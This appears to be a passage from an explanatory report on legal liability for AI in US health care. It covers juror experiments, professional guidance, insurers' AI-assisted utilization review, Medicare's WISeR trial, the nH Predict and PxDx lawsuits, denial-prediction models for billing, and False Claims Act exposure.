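The later study also included 248 German hospital physicians, since German courts rely on medical experts. They were more lenient than the laypeople but also preferred that the physician accept standard advice, rating her 6.03 when she accepted it and 5.31 when she rejected it. They considered it just as reasonable to accept the nonstandard dose as the standard one.

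Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a larger effect in radiology. They asked more than 1,300 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the description didn't mention AI. The share was half when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

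Participants who learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of scans it marks as clear that contain a problem, were more favorable to the radiologist. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, this information lowered the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise imagine AI "is magic and gets everything perfect."

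The order in which a radiologist reads a scan and sees the AI's result also matters. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When he had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when he had first read it alone and then again with the AI. The journal *Nature Health* published the study on March 10, 2026, according to Penn State. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer, so a radiology practice would have to weigh the extra time against the lower risk of losing a lawsuit.

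These experiments suggest that a physician who disagrees with the software needs a better explanation than one who agrees with it. But the participants only read short descriptions, and Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would normally hear experts from both sides. Many malpractice claims also settle before a jury hears them, although the lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

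Every scenario also ended in an injury. Participants never judged a physician who overrode the software and saved the patient, because such a patient has no reason to sue. Tobia and colleagues therefore caution that if a physician is very confident the advice would harm her patient, that danger could and should outweigh the legal advantage of accepting it.

Some jurors may want to blame the software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harms involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping and a loss of data. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. After explaining that an AI system is not a legal person, the researchers asked participants to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that had deployed the AI. Depending on how the researchers counted, part of the AI's share moved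 to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI. None of the scenarios involved a physician using AI to treat a patient, so the result is only suggestive for malpractice. But a physician who consults an AI system is its user, and a similar shift in blame is one way she could become the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues describe.

### What physicians and their professional bodies say

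Physicians mostly expect to carry the responsibility. One physician interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) said of prescribing with AI that "it's still 100% on me." Medical Economics (2025) reports on focus groups that law professor Sara Gerke's team held with 18 American and European surgeons. The surgeons generally accepted that the final responsibility was theirs. They did not yet consider AI part of the standard of care, but many thought it would become part of it.

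British hospital staff are more divided. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 people at one NHS trust in the West Midlands, including clinicians, administrators and AI developers. Of the 40, 28 (70%) said clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patient outcomes, and 23 (57.5%) said developers or the institution should share it, so at least 11 held both views. One doctor said that he signs the treatment orders but asked how much of the blame for wrong advice should fall on the developers. Nouis and colleagues don't claim that their results apply elsewhere. Only six of the 28 clinicians interviewed were doctors, and most of the others worked in laboratories.

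The same interviews show why a physician might worry about records of AI use. An administrator at the trust said that staff log every AI recommendation and any override so they can investigate repeated errors. One of the physicians in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* feared that documenting such choices could affect her liability. Newer systems could record much more. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental system for emergency care that stores the probability of every option at each step. In one case, it put the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 45% after a scan of the abdomen and 96% after a scan of the chest. If a physician had sent that patient home, the patient's lawyer could show the jury the 96% figure. The same log could help a physician who decided before the chest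 scan.

American regulators place the responsibility on the physician. In April 2024, delegates of the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license and discipline physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), the policy makes physicians accountable for how they use AI and for the outcomes, and recommends using it only to supplement their own judgment. Payne (2024), in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*, adds that physicians are accountable even when a hospital or other employer supplies the software.

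The policy isn't binding, as JD Supra notes, but it comes from the boards that could bring a disciplinary case. It assumes that a physician is involved. FSMB (2026) has since asked a workgroup to recommend how boards should regulate AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision.

The American Medical Association would divide liability differently. Its policy since 2019 has been that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. Under this policy, an organization that requires physicians to use a system, and so prevents them from limiting the risk, should bear the resulting liability, and developers of autonomous systems for diagnosis or treatment should be liable for those systems' failures. The association represents physicians, who would benefit from this arrangement, and its policy doesn't bind courts.

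Responsibility at the infusion clinic would differ under the two positions. The manager chose the software, and the physician may have had no say. Under FSMB's policy, the physician is still responsible for what she does with it. The clinic would bear more of the liability under the AMA's policy if it had required her to follow the software's advice.

### A forecast about the insurer

All of this concerns advice about the patient's condition or treatment. A payment forecast concerns the insurer, so it can't be standard or nonstandard care. None of the experiments described above showed jurors such a forecast.

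Suppose the physician sees a forecast that the insurer is unlikely to pay for the drug she prefers, and she prescribes a cheaper one that works less well for this patient. If the patient is harmed, a court would ask whether a competent physician would have chosen the cheaper drug for that patient. The physician could not defend her choice by showing that the forecast was correct, because the patient's medical need was the same whether or not the insurer would pay.

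A California appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *Wickline v. State of California* (1986). Lois Wickline had complications after surgery on an artery, and her doctor asked the state's Medicaid program for eight more days in the hospital. The program approved four. The doctor discharged her without asking for more time, and she later lost her leg. The court held that the state was not liable. It added that a physician who accepts a payer's limits without protest, against his own medical judgment, cannot avoid ultimate responsibility for the patient's care. That comment was not part of the holding, because the court was deciding only the state's liability. But it applies even more strongly to a doctor who acts on a forecast of denial, since the insurer hasn't refused anything yet.

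### What the physician may do with a low forecast

The physician may write a fuller note. If the patient has already tried the insurer's preferred drug and had a bad reaction, the physician should record the date, the dose and what happened. Medicare law supports this, because the program pays only for care that is reasonable and necessary, and a provider must supply the information needed to work out what Medicare owes. The physician can use the forecast to see which true facts the insurer is likely to look for.

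She may also request authorization before treatment and appeal if the insurer refuses. *Wickline* gives her a legal reason to appeal whenever she believes the patient needs the care. An appeal might need only a letter explaining why the alternatives won't work.

Discussing the cost with the patient is also proper. Under Opinion 11.2.4 of the AMA's Code of Medical Ethics, physicians should inform patients about all appropriate treatment options and about financial incentives, formularies and other tools that influence their recommendations. A payment forecast on the ordering screen is arguably such a tool. If two drugs would suit the patient equally well, she may reasonably prefer the one her insurer is more likely to cover. The physician should present this as a question of cost and not suggest that the drug more likely to be covered is medically better.

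If a clinic expects traditional Medicare to refuse a normally covered treatment as medically unnecessary, it must give the patient written notice beforehand, with the reason and an estimate of the cost. Otherwise it generally cannot charge the patient for it. "The software predicts a 30% chance of payment" would be a poor reason to give, because the patient can't tell from it which coverage rule is in doubt.

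### What the physician may not do

A clinician may not change a diagnosis to get a drug paid for. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1035, it is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in connection with payment for health care, whether by a private insurer or a public program. A false diagnosis can also make the resulting bill a false claim. The AMA's principles require honesty in all professional interactions, with no exception for helping a patient. The false entry may harm the patient too, because it stays in her record and another physician may treat her for a condition she doesn't have.

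The difference between a more complete note and a false one is usually clear. Adding "Methotrexate caused liver problems in March" makes the note more complete if that happened. If the patient never took methotrexate, the statement is a lie, even if the physician is right that the drug would have harmed the patient. The physician should instead write down why she expects the harm.

The clinician also may not withhold necessary care to protect the clinic's income. Opinion 11.2.2 of the AMA's code forbids physicians to place their own financial interests above their patients' welfare, and malpractice law lets patients recover damages if substandard care injures them. Hospital emergency departments have a stricter duty under the federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act, which prohibits them from delaying screening or stabilizing treatment to ask how a patient will pay.

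An infusion clinic is in a harder position, because most of its treatments are not emergencies and it may not survive giving away a drug that costs thousands of dollars a dose. The law doesn't generally require it to treat everyone for free. But the physician can't quietly leave the patient untreated. The physician should explain what treatment the patient needs and why the clinic may not be able to provide it, and help her find another source, such as a hospital infusion center or the drug manufacturer's assistance program. If the clinic ends her care, it must give her enough notice to find another provider, or she may have a claim for abandonment.

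### Signing a note that software drafted

Some physicians now use software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. The draft becomes the physician's statement when she signs it. Medicare's manual for its claims reviewers treats notes written by human scribes the same way. The physician's signature affirms that the note adequately documents the care, and the scribe doesn't have to sign. A physician who signs a draft from software is in much the same position, and she can't excuse an error by saying she didn't type it.

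A small error in a recorded time can change the bill. Infusion codes cover the first hour and each additional hour, but the clinic can bill an additional hour only if the infusion runs more than 30 minutes into it. The clinic can therefore bill one hour for a 75-minute infusion and two hours for a 95-minute one. If the software transcribes the stop time incorrectly, the clinic may bill for an hour of treatment the patient didn't receive. The biller is unlikely to catch this, because the code will match the note.

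The physician should therefore give most attention to the statements that support payment: the diagnosis, the drugs the patient has already tried, the dose, and the start and stop times. She or the nurse can check the start and stop times against the infusion pump's record. If the same vendor supplies both the note software and the payment forecast, the physician should also watch for phrases that appear because insurers favor them. For example, the note may include "the patient failed conservative therapy," which may raise the chance of payment, when nobody said it during the visit.

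### Discrimination by decision support tools

The clinic may have a further duty if its software treats some groups of patients worse than others. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal funds. Under that section, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, that bars providers from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. As issued, the regulation also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

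The regulation covers tools that support clinical decisions. HHS explained when issuing it that tools for billing and other administrative work fall outside the definition. A payment forecast that only the biller sees would therefore probably not count. But the physician at the infusion clinic sees the same forecast while she is choosing a drug, so it arguably supports a clinical decision. If it does, the clinic would have to look for a risk of discrimination and try to reduce it, because models that predict denials often use the patient's age and sex. For example, if the model has learned that insurers refuse a drug more often for older patients, the physician may gradually stop offering it to them.

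The federal regulation places these duties on the provider. Colorado passed a law in 2026 that also applies to the developer, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. When someone sues under the state's antidiscrimination law over an important decision that automated technology materially influenced, the court decides how much of the fault lies with the technology's developer and how much with the organization that deployed it.

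The infusion clinic could avoid much of this risk by showing the physician the forecast only after she has chosen a drug. She could still use it to decide how much to write in the note and whether to request authorization before the first infusion.

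## Who decides when an insurer refuses to pay for care?

After a physician at an infusion clinic chooses a drug, the patient's insurer decides whether to pay for it. Medicare's rules for private plans and the laws of several states require a clinician to decide or review any refusal on medical grounds. But insurers use software to sort requests before a clinician sees them, so a clinician's signature on a denial doesn't show how much of the decision the clinician made.

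### From request to denial

Insurers check whether care is medically necessary through a process called "utilization review". State regulators surveyed 93 insurers and found that 84% used AI or machine learning for some purpose, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). Those purposes include prior authorization and less sensitive tasks, such as running disease management programs.

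Software would typically check the clinic's request for authorization first, comparing the patient's diagnosis, dose and earlier treatments with the insurer's criteria. If everything matches, the software approves the request and no person looks at it. Otherwise, the request goes to a reviewer, often a nurse, who can approve it or ask for more records. If the reviewer cannot approve it, a physician or another qualified clinician considers it and signs any denial based on medical necessity.

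Insurers point to that last step when they say that AI never denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters in July that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and that Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements. Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, accepts that this is technically true but objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway." Ensemble handles billing for providers, who are on the other side of these disputes.

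Software that denies no requests itself can still affect who is refused care, because it selects which requests go to physicians. Suppose an insurer's physicians deny 30% of the requests that reach them. If the software sends them 10% of one clinic's requests and 40% of another's, the first clinic has 3% of its requests denied and the second has 12%. The second clinic's patients are then four times as likely to face a refusal, though patients at both clinics may be equally ill and the second clinic may simply write shorter notes.

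How much harm this does depends on the physicians. If they approved every request that met the criteria, the extra scrutiny would delay care for the second clinic's patients without depriving them of any they were entitled to. But physicians make mistakes, and medical necessity leaves room for judgment, so patients whose requests are reviewed more often will also be wrongly denied more often. The insurers' claim correctly identifies who issues a denial but leaves out others who influence it. The manager who sets the software's approval threshold, though not named on denial letters, bears some of the responsibility.

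### Who must review a denial

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened its rules for them in 2023 and issued guidance on algorithms in February 2024. California and Arizona have since passed their own laws for the insurers they regulate.

| Rule | Who must review the denial | What the reviewer must consider | Can software be the sole basis? |
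|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage regulations and 2024 guidance | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | The patient's medical history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes | No |
| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances | No. Software may not itself deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
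| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026 | The insurer's medical director, who must review each denial individually | The case itself, using independent medical judgment | No. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from any source |

The federal guidance applies to software that predicts how long a patient will need care. According to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024), a plan may use the prediction to assist its decision but may not end a service based on the prediction alone. If the software predicted 17 days in a nursing facility and the patient still cannot walk on day 17, the plan has to consider her actual condition.

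An insurer can fairly easily satisfy a ban on using software as the "sole basis" for a decision. If a physician glances at the chart before accepting the software's recommendation, the insurer can argue that the decision had a second basis. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for the review or prevents the physician from seeing the recommendation first. California's law is stronger because it also requires the software to take account of the patient's individual circumstances and the insurer to check the software's accuracy periodically. Arizona's reference to "any source" is also useful because it covers a nurse's summary or a contractor's report as well as an algorithm.

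Other states have similar laws. In Illinois, only a "clinical peer" may deny coverage as not medically necessary, and the denial cannot be based solely on an automated process. States continued to legislate on AI in health care in 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and Iowa added a law on insurers' reviews that year.

### Patients and denials outside the rules

Many patients get no protection from these state laws. Large employers often pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurance company only to administer the plan. ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, generally exempts these self-funded plans from state insurance law, and KFF notes that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. Two patients at a California infusion clinic could carry cards from the same insurance company and have their requests sorted by the same software, but SB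 1120 would protect only the patient whose plan is not self-funded.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The department recently brought a case against a large claims administrator, alleging that it had denied claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each one. The administrator agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate patients. Medicaid's rules for private plans require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to decide on a denial, but they do not mention AI.

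Almost all of the laws also apply only to denials based on medical necessity, so an insurer may still let software reject a claim for a missing code or an excluded service. As the HealthCare.gov figures showed, insurers rarely record medical necessity as the reason for denying a claim. It probably matters more in prior authorization, where the insurer is more often judging whether the patient needs the care, but the infusion clinic's biller will still handle many denials that no clinician had to review.

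Enforcement is uneven too. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated review system at any time, but patients can seldom tell from a denial letter whether software played a part. Only a few states require insurers to disclose that they use AI. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while preserving general consumer protection. KFF says it is unclear whether state rules on insurers' reviews would survive.

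### Medicare's WISeR trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026. It then began a six-year trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial started with 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A provider can request approval beforehand or have the claim reviewed after treatment but before payment. In each state, a private technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI, and a human clinician must review every denial.

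CMS had some reason to pick these services. A KFF analysis, summarized in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, found that Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes made up 83% of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent nationwide on the selected services in 2024.

The main objection is that CMS pays each company a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. According to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, a post in the insurer-critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the share can reach 25%, and CMS's actuary warned that this arrangement gave the companies "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible."

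CMS built in two safeguards against this. A company loses its payment for a denial that is overturned on appeal, and it earns less if its decisions score poorly on timeliness and accuracy. But the reduction for low scores is only 5–10%, according to records that the digital-rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing CMS. If a company's share is 20% and it denies a $2,000 procedure, it earns $400, or $360 after the largest reduction. It earns nothing if it approves the procedure. Losing the payment on appeal is the stronger deterrent, but only if patients or their doctors appeal.

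The early months went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to four of the six companies about problems such as backlogs and missing decision letters. The New Jersey company, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although it had agreed to decide within three. A report from Senator Cantwell's office (2026) says that approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from one to three before the trial. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who hadn't known he needed approval for a routine spinal injection and had to make a second trip, spending ten hours on the road in all.

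Approval rates were low as well. In Texas, about 62% of requests received initial approval, rising to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that failed the first screening. They were clearly not approving denials automatically, but the first screening had held up many requests that deserved approval, and every final denial came from the requests it held up. These figures cover one state for a short period. In Washington, the company Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF's records.

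Patients in the six states also received less of this care. In an October 2026 research letter in *JAMA*, Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the trial began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that visits for epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and visits for the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said the study cannot show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary." It also measures the effect of requiring approval at all, so it cannot show how much the AI contributed.

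CMS replies that WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and that licensed clinicians, not AI, recommend non-payment. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office responsible for the trial, said the agency expected approval rates to differ from those in Medicare Advantage "particularly at the outset", according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. CMS also postponed two of the services to allow more time to prepare.

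Congress has not stopped the trial. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for some claims to the companies and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*, WISeR continued under a temporary spending law due to expire on December 11, 2026, and CMS still planned to add services. CMS also planned to exempt providers with a strong record of compliance.

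### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Patients have challenged Medicare Advantage insurers over a program called nH Predict, which estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need by comparing them with about six million other patients in a database. The estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth along with other plaintiffs in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to cut off payment for care. UnitedHealth denies using the program to make coverage decisions.

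The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" also comes from the lawsuit. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true rate could be much lower than 90%, though it could still be high.

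According to the same newsletter, internal documents from naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate, employees had a strong personal reason not to depart from the prediction, even though they had formal authority to do so.

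The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs proceed with those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs could argue that using AI instead broke that promise.

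In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents showing how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace physicians' decisions, and what savings it expected. UnitedHealth must also disclose who sits on its internal AI review board, but it may withhold the program's source code and data. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate staff report that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a link, but the order does not settle whether the program makes coverage decisions.

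The plaintiffs want to represent everyone UnitedHealth treated this way, and in May the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether they can. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defense against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### The lawsuit over PxDx

The plaintiffs in the case against Cigna, filed in California in July 2023, allege that a system called PxDx picks out claims that don't match preset criteria and lets Cigna's doctors deny them in batches without opening the patients' files. They say doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures come from a ProPublica news investigation that Cigna calls "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives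 Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

If the plaintiffs are right, a doctor formally made each of those denials. They also describe PxDx as applying fixed rules without making predictions, so a law that covered only AI might not apply to it. California's SB 1120 avoids this problem because it also covers algorithms and other software tools.

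The court has made one finding about how Cigna handled individual claims. In March 2025, it examined evidence about three of the six plaintiffs and found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. Cigna's medical officer had testified in writing that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three had received none. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) therefore removed these three plaintiffs from the parts of the case about PxDx. The judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits.

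The judge allowed claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to act in plan members' interests, to go forward. He did so because Cigna's own terms require a doctor to evaluate whether care is needed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Courts generally assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't confirm the 1.2-second figure. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

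Both lawsuits depend heavily on the insurers' written promises. Unless a statute requires physicians to decide, an insurer could reduce its exposure to such claims by no longer promising that they will.

### How AI could improve the reviews

Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, and three colleagues argue in the journal *Health Affairs* that AI could fix some of the faults in insurers' reviews or make them worse. Medicare Advantage plans approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023, so they argue that software that approved the clear cases at once would spare many patients a wait and give reviewers more time for difficult ones. According to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026), they also expect that AI could help clinic staff find the records an insurer needs before sending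 a request, and could draft appeals, which few patients now attempt.

Mello and colleagues also explain how the same tools could do harm. An insurer's reviewers may lack the time, expertise or incentive to question a recommendation. Software that learns from past coverage decisions will repeat the mistakes in them. It may also lack important facts, such as whether a patient leaving a rehabilitation hospital has help at home. If nobody can tell why the software made a recommendation, the patient will find it hard to challenge the recommendation.

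Insurers have not published the data that would show which of these effects is larger. Sutter wants them to report approval, denial and reversal rates separately for requests the software sends to a clinician and those it doesn't. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats asked CMS for comparable figures on WISeR (Office of Representative DelBene, 2026).

An insurer could also test its software's routing by having physicians review a random sample of the requests the software approved, mixed with those it held back, without telling them which were which. If the physicians refused both groups at similar rates, the software would be exposing some patients to a possible denial without identifying those who need the care least.

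## What do billing and coding staff answer for?

A clinic's coders choose the codes for a claim and its billers send it to the insurer. Both answer for whether the claim matches the care recorded in the clinical note. A denial model estimates how likely the insurer is to deny the claim. Insurers sometimes pay inaccurate claims and deny accurate ones, so the estimate doesn't show whether a claim is accurate.

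### How a model predicts a denial

Deep Claim, a network Kim and colleagues built in 2020, is old but shows the steps clearly. It first turns each claim into a list of more than 3,000 numbers representing its procedures, diagnoses, total charge, insurer, dates, and the patient's age and other details. Rare codes share a single "other" entry. The cutoff for procedures was 500 appearances in the data, so a model built this way could not distinguish a newly approved infusion drug from any other rare item.

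The network then compresses the list to fewer than 100 numbers that reflect how the procedures, diagnoses and other details combine. It uses these numbers to estimate the chance of denial, the likely reasons and the response date. It also scores each field of the claim by how strongly changing that field would affect the prediction. In the published example, the five highest-scoring fields were all diagnoses.

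A high score means the prediction is sensitive to a field, but the field may still be correct. The score gives the biller a reason to reread the note. If she instead tries other diagnoses until the risk falls, she is fitting the claim to the insurer's habits. Kim and colleagues recognized this danger and wrote that a real product would need safeguards against fraudulent use.

The researchers trained the network on the earlier of their 2,905,026 claims and tested it on the later ones. They set the threshold for flagging claims so that 95% of flagged claims were real denials (95% precision), then measured recall, the share of all denials that the network flagged. On the first of the two health systems, Deep Claim caught 47.48% of denials and the best older method caught 38.85%. The difference is 8.63 percentage points, or 22.21% of the older method's figure, which the paper reports as a "22.21%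 relative recall gain".

In a batch of 10,000 claims from that health system, insurers would deny about 1,431. Deep Claim would flag roughly 715 claims and correctly identify 679 denials, while the older method would find 556. Deep Claim would still miss about 752 denials, so the biller can't treat an unflagged claim as safe. On the second health system, the relative gain over the older method was only about 12%. The paper did not test whether staff who used the predictions collected more money.

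### Which claim to check first

A biller who can't reread every claim will probably use the forecast to decide which ones to check first. A simple method is to rank claims by expected loss, which is the chance of denial multiplied by the amount. A $9,000 infusion with a 20% chance of denial has an expected loss of $1,800, compared with $180 for a $200 office visit with a 90% chance. The biller would check the infusion claim first, even though the insurer will probably pay it.

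A better ranking would also consider what her work could change. If the insurer doesn't cover the infusion drug, rereading the claim won't help, but the office visit claim may only need a missing date. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that providers can recover 63% of denials, at an administrative cost of almost $120 per claim. Contesting the office visit claim after a denial could therefore cost more than half of what the claim is worth.

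Lodhiya and McManus, whose software finds patterns in claims that insurers have already denied or underpaid, also recommend prioritizing claims by the money at stake. At the larger of two hospital systems, they counted $9.63 million in possible recoveries, but the patterns the software showed staff covered only 13.8% of that amount. Many of the expensive denials fit no pattern, so staff still had to examine them individually. Both researchers work for the company that sells the software, and they did not track how much the hospitals recovered.

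The manager who chooses how claims are ranked answers for the claims at the bottom of the list. If small claims miss their filing deadlines because the biller never reached them, she has done what she was told. The manager could prevent this by moving any claim close to its deadline to the top.

### Advice based on a correlation

The system that Campos and colleagues designed also recommends what to do about a risky claim. For one synthetic claim of $8,909, its model estimated a 79.8% chance of denial. The biggest factor in that estimate was a processing time of 55 days, longer than for 92% of claims. With a typical processing time, the estimate fell to 7.2%, so its first recommendation was to speed up processing.

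A biller preparing a claim couldn't do much with this advice. The paper defines processing time as the number of days before adjudication, the insurer's decision on the claim. The biller can submit the claim promptly and answer requests for records quickly, but she can't make the insurer decide sooner. The model learned from finished claims, so it used a processing time that staff wouldn't know before submission. Its accuracy at that point would probably be lower than in the published test.

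The data also can't show that delay causes denials. Campos and colleagues generated their claims with a program that made processing times depend partly on denial rates, so they built in the link themselves. In the slowest quarter of claims, 72.8% were denied, compared with 11% to 13% in each of the other three quarters. With real claims, a similar pattern could appear because insurers take longer over claims they already doubt.

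The system's other advice on the same claim should also make a biller cautious. It calculated that obtaining prior authorization would raise the chance of denial to 94.3%, although claims with an approved authorization had a below-average denial rate in the data. It also suggested a narrative linking the patient's knee replacement, a biologic drug and a diagnosis of migraine. Only the clinician could say whether such a link exists, so a biller who wrote that narrative on the software's suggestion alone would be inventing medical evidence.

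Campos and colleagues report that 98% of the numbers in the system's reports matched its evidence, and that 214 of 216 citations led to passages it had retrieved. Those checks show that the reports were faithful to the system's inputs, but not that its advice would prevent a denial. A clinic could test this by choosing half of its pending claims at random for faster follow-up and comparing the results with the other half.

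### What the False Claims Act requires

A claim is a statement of fact as well as a request for money. On the standard paper form for physicians' services, the provider certifies that the information is true, accurate and complete and that the services were medically necessary. A false claim for money from a federal program such as Medicare can violate the False Claims Act. The Act covers anyone who "knowingly presents, or causes to be presented" such a claim, according to the text reprinted by PolicyRisk, a website on federal law.

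The U.S. Code (GPO, 2010) defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no proof of a specific intent to defraud. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes a 1999 federal appeals court decision which held that negligence and innocent mistakes don't create liability under the Act.

| State of mind | Example at the infusion clinic | Is it "knowing"? |
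|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The biller sees that an infusion lasted 75 minutes and bills for two hours | Yes |
| Deliberate ignorance | The manager hears that the software adds false codes and cancels the audit that would confirm it | Yes |
| Reckless disregard | The biller keeps accepting every suggested code unread after repeated warnings that many are wrong | Probably |
| Negligence | The biller reads the note carefully but misses one wrong code | No |

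The Act makes no exception for codes that software suggested. A biller who accepts a wrong code from software that has passed the clinic's tests may be merely careless. If she keeps accepting codes the same way after an audit finds that one in ten lacks support, her conduct is much harder to defend. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the defendant's own beliefs matter, not what a reasonable person might have believed. Audit results, emails about errors, and a log showing that she accepted 300 codes in a minute would therefore be important evidence.

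A clinic could reasonably argue that it took care without having someone read every note if it tests its coding software on a regular sample, fixes the errors and sends unusual cases to a coder. The argument is weaker if staff must click to approve every code but have no time to read the notes.

Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The court may reduce the damages to twice the loss if the defendant reports the violation early and cooperates. Private insurers can't use the Act to recover their own money, but making false statements about health care payments is a federal crime even when the claim goes to a private insurer.

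### Returning money after a mistake

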